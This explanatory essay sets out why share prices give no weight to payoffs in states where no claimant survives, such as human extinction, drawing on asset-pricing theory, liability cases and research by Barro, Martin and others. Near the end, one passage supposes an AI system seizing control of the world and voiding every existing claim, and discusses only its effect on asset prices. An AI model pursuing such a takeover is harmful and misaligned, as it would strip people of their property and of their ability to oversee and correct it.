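# Why market value ignores extinction and other states with no surviving claimants

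## Share prices, market value and who collects

A company's market value is the total price of its shares. Investors pay that price for the money they expect to collect later. If an outcome kills every investor, nobody is left to collect, so a company that makes such an outcome more likely need not be worth any less on the stock market. This matters for how boards run companies that work with dangerous technology, and for whether anyone can infer the risk of human extinction from financial prices.

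Suppose two companies will earn identical profits in every future in which people survive, so their expected profits are the same. The first makes office furniture, and the second works on a technology that has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within the year. The second is plainly the worse company to have around, but a buyer has no financial reason to prefer shares in either, because both would be worthless if everyone died. The next section derives this result, which requires some vocabulary from finance and law, and distinguishes it from looser claims that people confuse with it.

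### What a share pays

A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after it has paid everyone else. *Valuation*, a finance text from Stanford, illustrates this with a company that owns one apple tree for one year. The tree yields 63 apples if the weather is good and 48 if it is bad. The company has also sold a bond that promises 20 apples whatever the weather, so its shareholders collect 43 apples in a good year and 28 in a bad one. Had the bond promised 60 apples, the shareholders would collect three in a good year and none in a bad one. In the bad year, the bondholders would take all 48 apples and go without the other 12, because shareholders in a limited company do not have to make up a shortfall.

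Real bankruptcies follow the same order, with bondholders, suppliers and employees paid before shareholders. *Bankruptcy for a Public Company*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns investors that ordinary shares in a bankrupt company are likely to be worthless.

Market value is the share price times the number of shares, so a company with 100 million shares at $50 each has a market value of $5 billion. That value depends on claimants, people who are alive and legally able to collect on a share, a bond, an insurance policy or a damages award. They need not be today's shareholders. When a shareholder dies, the heirs take over the claim, so one investor's death doesn't change the price.

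Investors pay less today for a dollar that arrives later, and calculating how much less is called discounting. The rate they use depends on what they could earn by lending the money instead. The real interest rate is the return on lending after subtracting inflation, so a loan at 5 percent earns roughly 2 percent in real terms in a year when prices rise by 3 percent. If $100 of today's purchasing power is due in ten years, it is worth about $82 now at a real rate of 2 percent and about $61 at a real rate of 5 percent.

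### States and state prices

Economists account for time by discounting and for uncertainty by dividing the future into states, each a complete way things might turn out. A state price is what investors pay today for one dollar delivered only if a given state occurs. *State Prices*, a Stanford teaching note, calls it the Arrow-Debreu price, after the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu.

Some ordinary contracts come close to being claims of this kind. *Valuation* points out that term life insurance pays only in states where the insured person is dead, and an annuity only in states where that person is alive. The life policy is worth buying because someone else survives to receive the money. Most securities are bundles of such claims. A security's value is its payment in each state times the price of that state, summed over all states. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary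 share that makes a single payment a year from now, in dollars of constant purchasing power.

| State next year | Probability | State price | Share pays | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 30% | $0.25 | $120 | $30.00 |
| Ordinary year | 60% | $0.57 | $100 | $57.00 |
| Disaster with survivors | 10% | $0.13 | $20 | $2.60 |

The share is worth $89.60. A claim that pays one dollar in each of the three states costs $0.95 and is certain to return a dollar, so the real interest rate is about 5.3 percent.

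State prices differ from probabilities. In the table, a dollar in the boom costs less than its 30 percent chance would suggest, and a dollar in the disaster costs more than its 10 percent chance would suggest. People are poorer in a disaster and value an extra dollar more, so they will pay more for it in advance than its probability alone would justify, as they do when they buy fire insurance. This assumes that the buyer or an heir will be there to spend the dollar. The table has no row for a no-claimant state, in which nobody can collect on any asset.

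The efficient market hypothesis addresses how good the probabilities are that investors use in such sums. It holds that share prices already reflect the information available to investors, so nobody can reliably beat the market by trading on what is publicly known. The hypothesis concerns information that bears on what shares will pay, so an efficient price can still leave out a great deal that people care about.

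### How harm to outsiders reaches a share price

A company's accounts leave out much of its effect on the world. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to the transaction that causes it. In Filan's (2024) interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, gives the example of an AI company whose customer uses its product in a way that risks injuring someone else. The price that the buyer and seller agree on does not include the risk to that third person.

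Companies do nonetheless pay for many externalities, and their shareholders bear the loss. After its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP said it had spent more than $27 billion on restoration and compensation, and it agreed to pay $4.5 billion in civil and criminal fines, as Claims Journal (2014) reported. In September 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent, which exposed it to as much as $18 billion in further penalties. BP's market value fell by nearly $9 billion that day because the ruling raised the amount it might have to pay, even though the Gulf was no more polluted than the day before.

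The lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup show even more clearly that share prices respond to who can collect for a harm, separately from the harm itself. Litigation has cost Roundup's maker, Bayer, more than $10 billion. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court heard the company's attempt to block suits from people who say it failed to warn them of a cancer risk. Analysts thought the hearing favored Bayer less clearly than they had expected, and the shares fell by as much as 6.5 percent in early trading, according to Bloomberg's *Bayer Gets Mixed Reception at Supreme Court on Roundup Suits*. Investors had learned more about who would be able to sue, but nothing new about whether Roundup causes cancer. Two months later the Court sided with Bayer. In *Supreme Court hands Bayer a shield against 200,000 Roundup cancer suits*, Whitehurst and Lieb (2026) expected the ruling to block thousands of claims.

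Investors often react to a possible liability well before a court rules on it. Bloomberg's *Edison Says It Found No Issues on Lines Near Eaton Fire* (2025) reported that shares in the utility Edison International lost 26 percent, or nearly $8 billion of market value, within days of the outbreak of the Los Angeles wildfires in January 2025, even though its chief executive said the company had detected no electrical fault on a transmission line near the start of the Eaton fire. In October he conceded that the company's equipment would likely be found to have played a part, and the shares fell by 3.3 percent at most (Bloomberg, *Edison Slumps as CEO Says ‘Likely’ Its Gear Linked to LA Blaze*, 2025). The efficient market hypothesis would predict roughly this if investors had allowed for most of the liability nine months earlier, though a single small move is weak evidence.

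Regulation can lower profits even without an accident, by banning a product or making it more expensive to build. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of nuclear power. He argues that a 1957 law capping the industry's liability and the safety rules that accompanied it have together almost entirely stifled new development.

That leaves customers, who can take their business elsewhere but do so most readily when they are the ones hurt. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, observes that an injured user can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, whereas an injured bystander has no business to withdraw. The evidence on pollution fits this. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in companies' market value after environmental violations with the legal penalties they faced. The two were similar in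 size, which leaves little room for a separate loss from damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and then repeated the analysis on newer data, where the share price losses were smaller and the reputational part was again too small, on average, to distinguish from zero. These studies cover ordinary lawbreaking, and a company that had killed thousands might well lose its customers too. Still, when the victims are outsiders, shareholders seem to bear the cost mainly through courts and regulators.

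Each of these channels depends on living people. A plaintiff has to sue and a court has to enforce the judgment, a regulator has to write the rule, or a customer has to shop elsewhere. In his interview with Filan, Weil uses the term "practically non-compensable" for harms that no lawsuit can remedy. These include extinction, a collapse severe enough to stop the legal system from working, and disasters that leave courts and victims in place but cost far more than the company and its insurers can pay, such as one that kills a million people. Weil notes in his essay that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm costs it nothing more. That limit comes from the company's ability to pay, while extinction removes the claimants, and the two affect prices differently.

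### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means no human is left alive. Philosophers use a wider term, existential catastrophe, for any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a tyranny that never ends.

Writers easily conflate extinction with existential catastrophe, which is a broader category. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh defines extinction as the complete loss of the species and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that "such a catastrophe" has a 1 in 6 chance of happening over the coming century. Later he correctly describes the same figure as an estimate for existential catastrophe. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answers put the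 chance of a very bad long-run outcome at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Those questions covered human extinction together with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

It may be right for moral philosophy to group permanent tyranny with extinction, but it is a mistake when analysing share prices. Under a permanent tyranny some people, if only the tyrants, could go on owning companies and drawing dividends, and investors today who hoped to be among them would pay for shares that did well in that state. An everlasting dictatorship can therefore be an existential catastrophe that is financially survivable, meaning that some people can still own and trade assets afterwards. For this reason, an estimate of existential risk cannot simply be read as the probability of a state with no claimants.

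Leigh adds that the people who would have been born later lose the most from extinction, if their lives count at all, yet they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue for damages. Even in a disaster with survivors, they have no claim that a court could enforce today.

### What people would pay to stay alive

People still value survival, and economists measure how much with the value of a statistical life. This is the amount of money people will trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by the size of that change. If someone will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Equivalently, a thousand such people would together pay $10 million for a measure expected to save one of them, though each is pricing only a small risk and not certain death.

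Filan roughly estimates that US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. Weil understands that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion, so the largest policies would cover about a thousand deaths at that valuation. Courts generally award less than the agencies' figure per death, which Weil says is largely because the usual measure of damages leaves out what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Even when a company is held liable, its shareholders can therefore pay less for a death than the person who died would have paid to prevent it.

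Market value differs from shareholder welfare, which is how well off shareholders are in everything they care about, including their own survival. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, ask why someone who would personally spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution should not want a company they part-own to do the same. Spending the $100 would lower the company's market value but might still be what its shareholders wanted. Likewise, the shareholders of the second company in the opening example could desperately want it to stop, even though their shares would not rise in value if it did.

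## Why no asset can pay for avoiding extinction

The furniture maker and the company with the dangerous technology are worth the same because neither share pays anything if everyone dies. A dollar in extinction is worth nothing, even though extinction is worse than any disaster in the table of state prices, and a dollar in the disaster there cost more than its probability would suggest. The difference comes from how state prices arise.

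### From payoffs to prices

Lecture notes from Queen's University (2020) treat every asset as a portfolio of claims that each pay in a single state, as the earlier table did for the share. Trading keeps the asset and the portfolio at the same price. If a share cost more than a portfolio of one-state claims with the same payoffs, traders could sell the share, buy the portfolio and keep the difference.

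A state price depends in turn on how much somebody wants a dollar in that state. Economists measure this by marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from spending one more dollar. Someone who buys a one-state claim gives up its price today and gains a dollar if the state occurs. People go on buying until the last dollar given up matters as much to them as the dollar they might gain, which leads to this formula:

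state price = patience × probability of the state × (marginal utility of a dollar in that state ÷ marginal utility of a dollar today)

Patience here is a number slightly below one, because people care a little less about next year than about now. The rest of the formula gives bad times extra weight. In *Asset Pricing*, Cochrane describes marginal utility as the fundamental measure of how an investor feels, and infers that an asset that does badly in a recession will sell for less than one that does equally badly in a boom. The earlier table fits this pattern. Dividing each state price by the state's probability gives $0.83 for the boom, $0.95 for the ordinary year and $1.30 for the disaster.

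The formula cannot value a payoff in extinction because it requires the marginal utility of somebody alive in that state. Nobody would give anything for a contract that pays a trillion dollars if humanity dies out and nothing otherwise, since neither the buyer nor any heir could spend the money. Sellers would gladly issue it for a cent, knowing that they would never have to pay, and competition among them would drive the price to zero. A payoff in extinction therefore adds nothing to the price of any share, bond or insurance policy, however large the payoff is.

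The argument holds only if no claimants survive. If even a small group survived with property to trade, they could value a dollar in that state highly today, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

### Peter Thiel's $100 share

The investor Peter Thiel made an early version of this argument in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment* (Hoover Institution, 2008). Thiel thought financial markets looked eerily complacent for a world with spreading nuclear weapons and other technologies that could end it. Part of his explanation was that betting on the apocalypse cannot pay, because pessimistic investors miss years of gains if it never comes and have nothing left to buy or sell if it does. A mutual fund manager may gain nothing from thinking about thermonuclear war, because there would be no mutual funds or managers afterward.

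Thiel applied this to share prices. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 each if globalization succeeds, which has a 1 in 10 chance, and that the alternative is "too terrible to consider". In theory a share should cost $10. But it will be worth $100 in every future where investors survive, so he asked whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, even up to $100. He suggested that a perceived lack of alternatives might push prices far above what they would be in calmer times.

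Both figures can be right, depending on what else the investor could do with the money. Here we ignore ordinary discounting and assume that the terrible alternative is extinction. Someone choosing between buying the share and spending the money today should pay about $10 for the share, because they are certain to enjoy today's spending, while the share has only a 1 in 10 chance of paying for anything. Someone who has already decided to save and is choosing between the share and a bond that promises $100 should value them equally, because they pay in the same futures. If the bond still costs nearly $100, so should the share. The two answers agree only if the bond's price also falls to $10, which implies an interest rate of 900 percent.

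A share price far above $10 could therefore mean that savers in general do not believe the odds, or have not acted on them, rather than that they are especially enthusiastic about the company.

Thiel's "secular apocalypse" covers more than extinction. He defined it as a world where capitalism fails, which includes wars and crises that drive rich countries into fascism or anarchy. People would survive those, and some would own things that others wanted. The $100 share might be worthless while farmland or gold was very valuable, so an investor who feared such a world could prepare for it. Thiel's claim that the pessimist always loses is true of extinction but too strong for the other disasters he applied it to.

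### Nobody can insure against extinction

No financial contract can insure anyone against extinction. Insurance moves money from states where people need it less to states where they need it more, and in extinction nobody is left to receive it. This is one true version of the claim that prices ignore extinction, but some other versions are false.

Thiel argued that a company that insures others against global catastrophe will probably keep much of the premium in any world where investors survive, whether or not it judged the risk correctly. In a year with no major catastrophe, the insurer keeps everything. He observed that insurance shares rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the industry could then charge higher premiums. After a surprise nuclear bombing, he expected some kind of government bailout or the cancellation of the policies. The insurer would face catastrophic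 losses only if no functioning market or government remained, and then "nobody might be left to collect them". He found it striking that Warren Buffett had moved his company, Berkshire Hathaway, toward insurance and reinsurance, which Thiel called perhaps one of the purest bets on the world holding together.

Short selling fails for the same reason. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. If the price goes to zero because everyone has died, the profit is at its maximum but no one is alive to collect it. A short seller can still make money if other investors become more afraid of extinction before it happens, but that is a bet on investors changing their minds while the world still exists.

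### Extinction risk still lowers prices

Prices still change when the risk of extinction rises, because an asset that pays only if people survive is worth less when survival is less likely.

The two claims were mixed together in a dispute about nuclear war in 2022, after Russia's attack on Ukraine. Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear conflict in the coming year at 10 percent, yet advised investors to "stay bullish on stocks" over that year. He reasoned that the make-up of a portfolio no longer matters once a missile is on its way, so from a purely financial point of view investors should "largely ignore existential risk". A Project Syndicate columnist replied in *Pricing existential risk* (Oman Observer, 2022) that Berezin was right about the portfolio but wrong to conclude that investors should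 ignore the risk. The fair value of a share is the discounted value of its expected future dividends, so it falls as a nuclear war that would end all profits, and therefore dividends, becomes more likely.

Suppose that a bond and a share will each pay $100 next year if anyone is alive, and that a dollar next year costs $0.95 today, so each asset costs $95. If there is now a 10 percent chance that everyone dies before the payment, every state with survivors becomes a tenth less likely. Every state price therefore falls by a tenth, as long as people's spending now and in those states is unchanged, and both assets drop to $85.50. Their prices are still equal, so an owner of one has no reason to swap it for the other. But someone who lends $85.50 and survives receives $100, so the implied interest rate has risen from about 5.3 percent to 17 percent. Averaged over survival and extinction, the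 expected return is still 5.3 percent, and the rest is compensation for the chance of never collecting.

Berezin was therefore right that an investor cannot escape the risk by moving from shares to bonds, but wrong to treat it as financially irrelevant, since a new 10 percent risk should take about a tenth off the value of both. The columnist thought that investors had underestimated the danger and that shares were in an "apocalypse-denial bubble". If so, investors who recognized the danger before any war would push prices down, and a short seller could profit.

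A persistent danger has a larger effect on assets that pay later. The extinction hazard is the probability per year that humanity is wiped out, given that it has survived so far. A dividend due in ten years arrives only if people survive all ten, so a constant hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. If a share pays a dividend of D dollars a year, growing at rate g forever, and investors discount at rate r, its price is D ÷ (r − g) with no extinction hazard and D ÷ (r + h − g) with a hazard of h. The table uses a discount rate of 5 percent and treats interest and dividends as accruing continuously.

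| Asset | Price with no hazard | Price with a 1% yearly hazard | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 due in one year | $0.95 | $0.94 | 1.0% |
| $1 due in ten years | $0.61 | $0.55 | 9.5% |
| $1 a year forever | $20.00 | $16.67 | 16.7% |
| $1 a year forever, growing 2% a year | $33.33 | $25.00 | 25.0% |

If the dividends grew by 4 percent a year, the same hazard would halve the price, from $100 to $50. Extinction risk can therefore change the relative prices of assets, but the change depends on when each asset pays, not on which company is causing the danger. For example, a furniture maker with fast-growing dividends would lose a larger share of its value than a reckless laboratory with flat ones.

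If the dangerous company in the earlier example could remove its 1 percent risk of extinction without giving up any profit, its shares would rise by about 1 percent. But so would the furniture maker's, and so would every other asset that depends on people being alive next year, so the company that made the world safer would not outperform the rest of the stock market.

The same result follows from how savers affect interest rates. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that if people expected humanity to die out next year, they would have no reason to save, so lenders would be scarce and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. They use the standard Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, in which r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance of death, σ is how much people want to keep their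 consumption even over time, and g is economic growth. With their baseline values of 1 percent for ρ, 1 for σ and 2 percent for g, the real interest rate is 3 percent. The formula predicts that an extinction risk of 1 percent a year would raise it to 4 percent.

### The loss of life has no weight in a price

Prices fall when extinction becomes more likely because future payments become less likely. The deaths themselves do not lower prices. Suppose the 10 percent chance of extinction were instead a 10 percent chance of a decree that canceled every existing share and bond without hurting anyone. The bond and the share in the example would still pay $100 with 90 percent probability and nothing otherwise, so each would still cost $85.50.

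The formula for a state price contains only marginal utilities, meaning the value of one more dollar to someone who is already alive. It leaves out how much better it is to be alive than dead. If everyone began to value being alive twice as much, but valued an extra dollar the same as before, state prices would not change, though people might spend more on safety products such as smoke alarms.

Extinction risk can lower the value of a person's assets by much less than the person would pay to avoid it. Suppose a person with $500,000 in shares and other assets faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction this year. The risk lowers the value of those assets by about $500. At the $10 million value of a statistical life that Filan attributes to US agencies, the same person would pay about $10,000, or twenty times as much, to remove an equal risk to their own life. That figure excludes anything they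 would pay to protect their children, as well as the interests of people not yet born.

The gap remains wide for larger risks. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated how much a benevolent planner, an imaginary decision-maker concerned with everyone's welfare, would give up to avoid extinction caused by advanced AI. The planner would sacrifice 87.5 percent of all consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. In the example above, the same risk lowered an asset's price by 10 percent.

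The contrast is sharper when extinction is further away. Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 92 percent of yearly consumption to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that same certainty lowers the price of a share with flat dividends by only about 0.7 percent, and the price of one whose dividends grow by 2 percent a year by about 5 percent. The planner's figure depends on debatable assumptions, including an optimistic baseline in which AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year. But the comparison with ordinary safety spending supports the same conclusion without relying on those assumptions.

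### Why extinction differs from zero consumption

A careless model can produce the opposite result, that a dollar is worth more in extinction than in any other state. This happens when the modeler describes extinction as a state with zero consumption.

In the utility functions that economists normally use, marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 4, a person whose consumption halves will value an extra dollar 16 times as much. At a tenth of the original consumption the multiple is 10,000, at a hundredth it is 100 million, and at zero it is infinite. A contract that paid one cent in extinction would then have an infinite price, even though nobody would be alive to spend the money.

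*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) attributes the high prices of AI shares to their use as a hedge against AI displacing people's incomes. Its model represents extinction by setting everyone's consumption to zero. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline, and in the proof of the main result the agents removed extinction from the calculation because the payoff there is zero. The resulting price formula is sensible, but that step does not justify it. The model assumes risk aversion above 1, so the zero payoff is multiplied by an infinite marginal utility, and zero times infinity has no definite value.

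Treating extinction as the limit of ever-worse disasters does not help. With risk aversion still at 4, suppose both consumption and dividends fall to a hundredth of their former level. The share pays a hundredth as much, but each dollar matters 100 million times as much, so the payoff counts a million times as heavily as it would in an equally likely state with no disaster. This weight keeps growing as consumption and dividends fall further toward zero. A modeler who then sets the term for extinction to zero has jumped from an enormous weight to none.

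In the preface, which he wrote himself, Chen lists the treatment of this case among the AI agents' minor mathematical errors, because "consumption in extinction is more cleanly modeled as undefined, not zero". A survivor with nothing to eat has zero consumption and would give almost anything for a meal, but when nobody exists, there is no consumption level to put into the formula and nobody to want anything. A modeler can handle this by summing over only the states that have claimants and letting their probabilities add up to less than one. The bond and share example used this method when it cut the probability of every surviving state by a tenth.

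The theory therefore implies that the weight on a payoff jumps from enormous, when a disaster leaves few resources for its survivors, to zero, when it leaves no survivors. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) studies wars and depressions that cut output per person by 15 to 64 percent. All of them left survivors who badly wanted whatever remained.

The agents' paper also needs a value for how bad extinction is, which is separate from what a dollar is worth in it. To determine whether a household would want to block AI, the paper sets the utility of extinction at zero. Every living person in the model has negative utility, however rich they are, so extinction ranks above any life. The paper notes that this makes its result conservative, since the household chooses to block AI even though the model ranks extinction above living. The utility assigned to extinction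 does not affect share prices in the model.

### Heirs, institutions and spending now

Many people save for their children and would value money that arrived after their own death. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) worked out how far concern for family can offset the risks of individual death and human extinction. In their model, a person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M), treating both risks alike. Someone who cares about their whole line of descendants, in a population of constant size, multiplies it by 1 − M alone, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, which kills the heirs as well. If both risks are 1 percent, the selfish person discounts the future by about 2 percent a year and the family-minded person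 by 1 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that if fear of extinction makes people more impatient, it makes them less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for projects that people believe will lower the risk, because that belief would make people more patient again. This exception is broad, since hardly anyone would fund a project to prevent extinction without believing that it might work. Their result is more convincing as an explanation of why people who fear extinction might neglect other long-term investments.

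Pension funds, university endowments and charitable foundations own shares, and some have outlasted many generations of trustees, but they could no more use their money after extinction than families could. That money is useful only because somebody can spend it on pensions, salaries or medicine. An endowment might still own a portfolio on paper, but nobody would be left to manage it or to sell the endowment anything. A foundation set up to protect the animals left behind would have to act before extinction, for example by building a reserve that could run without people.

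AI systems that outlived humanity are a harder case. If they could own property and trade, a dollar might be worth something to them, and the state would have owners in an economic sense. This would affect prices today only if someone with money now wanted dollars in that future. An AI system with its own funds might, but AI systems do not currently hold shares in their own right, so any effect now would have to come from people who wish such systems well, who are presumably few. Even if their demand gave those dollars a price, it would reflect what the money was worth to the surviving AI systems and would not account for the human deaths.

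The remaining objection is that investors who expect to die would sell their shares and spend the money. Some evidence suggests that individuals do plan less for the future when they expect a shorter life. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that typically causes death at around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these are risks to individuals, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects real interest rates.

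In the bond and share example, prices fall because investors want to spend now. They cannot all sell, because somebody has to own every share, so the price falls until enough people are willing to hold on in the hope of surviving. It could fall by somewhat less than the full 10 percent, because people who spend more and invest less today will be poorer next year if they survive, and each dollar they receive then will be worth more to them.

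## Catastrophes that leave some claimants alive

A payoff after extinction adds nothing to an asset's price because nobody would be left to want it. But investors can care a great deal about disasters that leave survivors, and economists have used the fear of such disasters to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe government debt.

### Rare disasters and share returns

Between 1889 and 1978, US shares earned an average of about 7 percent a year after inflation, while short-term government debt and similar loans earned 0.8 percent. Economists call this gap the equity premium. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott found that a standard model, in which good and bad years differ only mildly, could explain a premium of at most about 0.4 percentage points.

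*The Equity Risk Premium* (Rietz, 1988) added rare crashes to an asset-pricing model. A crash cuts dividends just when investors are poorest, so they will hold shares only if returns in normal years are high. If no crash happens for a long time, shareholders earn those high returns without suffering the loss, and shares look puzzlingly profitable.

The more severe the crash, the less risk aversion Rietz's model needs to match the historical premium. If a crash that halves output has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the required risk aversion is about 6.7, which is more than most economists find plausible. If the crash instead leaves only about 2 percent of output, a risk aversion of about 1 is enough.

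Many economists doubted that crashes were frequent or severe enough to explain the equity premium, so Barro counted them. Across 35 countries in the twentieth century, he found 60 episodes in which output per person fell by at least 15 percent, or a 1.7 percent chance per country per year. The average fall was 29 percent. With a risk aversion of 4, his model produces an equity premium of 0.16 percentage points without disasters and 3.6 points with them, or 5.4 points after allowing for company debt. The actual premium in seven rich countries was about 7 points. However, the 5.4 points drop to 2.4 if risk aversion is 3, so the theory's success depends heavily on risk aversion, which economists cannot observe directly.

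### The end of the world in the same model

*Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro 2005), an earlier version of this work, includes both a disaster that people survive and the end of the world. Its baseline assumes a 1 percent yearly chance that output halves and risk aversion of 3, which give a safe interest rate of 2.6 percent and an equity premium of 3.4 percentage points.

Raising the chance of the survivable disaster to 1.5 percent lowers the safe rate to −0.7 percent and raises the premium to 5 percentage points. People save more because they fear being poor, and they particularly want assets that will hold their value. By contrast, adding a 1 percent yearly chance that the world ends raises the safe rate by one percentage point, as in the Ramsey calculation, and leaves the premium unchanged because shares and safe debt would be equally useless.

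Share prices also move in opposite directions. They start at 24.7 times yearly earnings, then rise to 39.2 times if the survivable disaster becomes more likely or fall to 19.6 times if the end of the world becomes possible. They rise in the first case because people in this model have few places to put their extra savings, so some of the money goes into shares. This rise applies only to a worldwide danger. In Barro's later paper, a danger confined to one country lowers share prices there if its investors can move their money abroad.

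### The price of protection

The abrupt change at extinction is clearest in the price of protection against a disaster. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a disaster with a 1 percent chance happens next year. The table again uses a risk aversion of 3 and ignores the small discount for waiting a year.

| Each survivor's consumption, compared with today | Value of an extra dollar, compared with today | Price of the contract |
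|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time | $0.01 |
| 75% | 2.4 times | $0.024 |
| 50% | 8 times | $0.08 |
| 25% | 64 times | $0.64 |
| 10% | 1,000 times | $10.00 |
| No survivors | Nobody to value it | $0.00 |

People would pay $10 for a possible payout of one dollar only if they could not store anything. Someone who could put a dollar's worth of food in a safe cellar would have the same protection for about a dollar. Storage would therefore limit the price, but the price would still drop to zero in the last row.

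Terrible outcomes can matter even more for the value of payments far in the future. In *On the Valuation of Long-Dated Assets*, Martin (2012) considered many paths the future could take. For each path, he multiplied an investment's return by how much investors on that path would value an extra dollar, after discounting for time. The average over all paths must equal one, because a dollar invested today is worth a dollar.

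Martin then simulated 400 paths over 250 years, using roughly the risk and reward of large US shares. Only two paths ended above one, and in theory the median result is below one millionth. The average depends on a few paths with enormous values, and one of the 400 rose above 2,700. In this example, shares did very badly on those paths and investors were desperate for money. A long run of poor years has the same effect as a sudden disaster.

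Martin applied this to a puzzle from the investor Warren Buffett. In 2008 Buffett considered an option that would compensate its owner if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell over 100 years. For $1 billion of shares, the standard formula gave a price of $2.5 million. Buffett assumed a 1 percent chance of a decline and an average loss of half if one occurred. He thought these assumptions extremely cautious, yet they implied an expected payout of only $5 million a century later. He concluded that the formula gave strange results over such long periods. But his calculation leaves out the most extreme paths, and it values a dollar in a ruined economy the same as a dollar in a rich one.

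Martin's calculation assumes that someone is alive to collect the payoff at the end of every path. If the few paths that account for most of the average ended in extinction instead of hardship, the investment would lose most of the value that comes from its payoff 250 years from now.

### Who could collect

A contract can become worthless even if some people survive a catastrophe. A lone survivor could not collect on it, because nobody would be left to pay. Millions of survivors would still need a seller with something to deliver and some way of enforcing the deal. Whether prices can respond to a catastrophe therefore depends on whether contracts could still be paid and enforced afterward, as well as on whether anyone survives.

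Suppose first that a pandemic kills 99 percent of people and cuts each survivor's consumption to a tenth, but contracts still hold. A buyer without heirs has a 1 in 100 chance of living to collect, but if they survive, they would value a dollar 1,000 times as much as before. If the pandemic has a 1 percent chance, the contract in the table is worth $0.10 to that buyer. If the survivors are no poorer than before, perhaps because they inherit everyone else's houses and supplies, the contract is worth a hundredth of a cent. Prices can respond strongly to mass death, but they mostly reflect how poor the survivors would be.

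In another case, people survive but lose their property rights. Barro's 2005 paper treats this as a random redistribution of all assets and finds that it affects returns the same way as the end of the world. A 1 percent chance of losing all property has the same effect as a 2 percent chance of losing half, because total consumption doesn't change and an extra dollar is worth no more than before. For falls in output, by contrast, a 1 percent chance of losing half matters much more than a 2 percent chance of losing a quarter.

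Share prices would fall in advance, as they would before the imaginary decree that canceled every share and bond. But people would still want wealth, so the price of anything they expected to keep could rise. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds, Swiss bank accounts and personal skills hold up better when war makes both shares and government debt unsafe.

Some markets have closed for good. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, describe how the communist revolutions in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 eliminated the rights of both domestic and foreign shareholders. The Shanghai stock exchange had already closed in December 1941, when Japanese forces arrived. It reopened in 1946, closed again in 1949, and had no successor until December 1990. The Russian market had a second total loss in 2022, this time without a revolution, according to a UBS yearbook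 covered by Investment Officer.

Shareholders in these markets lost their claims, but investors elsewhere could still collect on other assets. Someone who feared a revolution could sell early and move the money abroad, so prices could respond before the market closed. Britain and Sweden both faced a threat of German conquest in the Second World War, and Białkowski and Ronn found that their financial markets reflected the countries' improving prospects as the war went on. This suggests that prices responded to the risk of conquest, although better prospects in the war would also have raised expected profits.

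If an AI system or a small group took over the whole world and voided every existing claim, investors would have no foreign market to escape to. People might be alive and even comfortable, but nobody could collect on an asset bought beforehand, so this would also be a no-claimant state. A rising chance of such a takeover would lower both share and bond prices, and no ordinary contract could insure against it, because the new rulers would not enforce the contract.

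Prices would behave differently if investors expected the rulers to honor some claims. For example, if investors expected shares in the company that built the AI to remain valid, those shares could rise as a takeover became more likely, while everything else fell. The price would then reflect who expected to be on the winning side, and would be a poor measure of how bad the takeover was for everyone else.

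### Inferring the odds of catastrophe from prices

In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson tried to use market data to judge how likely the worst disasters are. He started from a model by Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang, who had estimated the pattern of sudden losses that best explains US share returns, interest rates and other economic data from 1947 to 2008. Their estimates imply a loss of about 4 percent every 1.4 years on average, and a 57 percent chance over 50 years of at least one shock that destroys 15 percent or more of the country's capital.

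Hanson extended their formula to larger losses. Over two centuries, it gives a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of a shock that destroys more than half of capital, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance of one that destroys at least 80 percent. He also tried an estimate based on historical contractions, which treats large disasters as more common. It put the chance of losing half of capital at 85 percent, but the chance of losing 95 percent at only one in a million.

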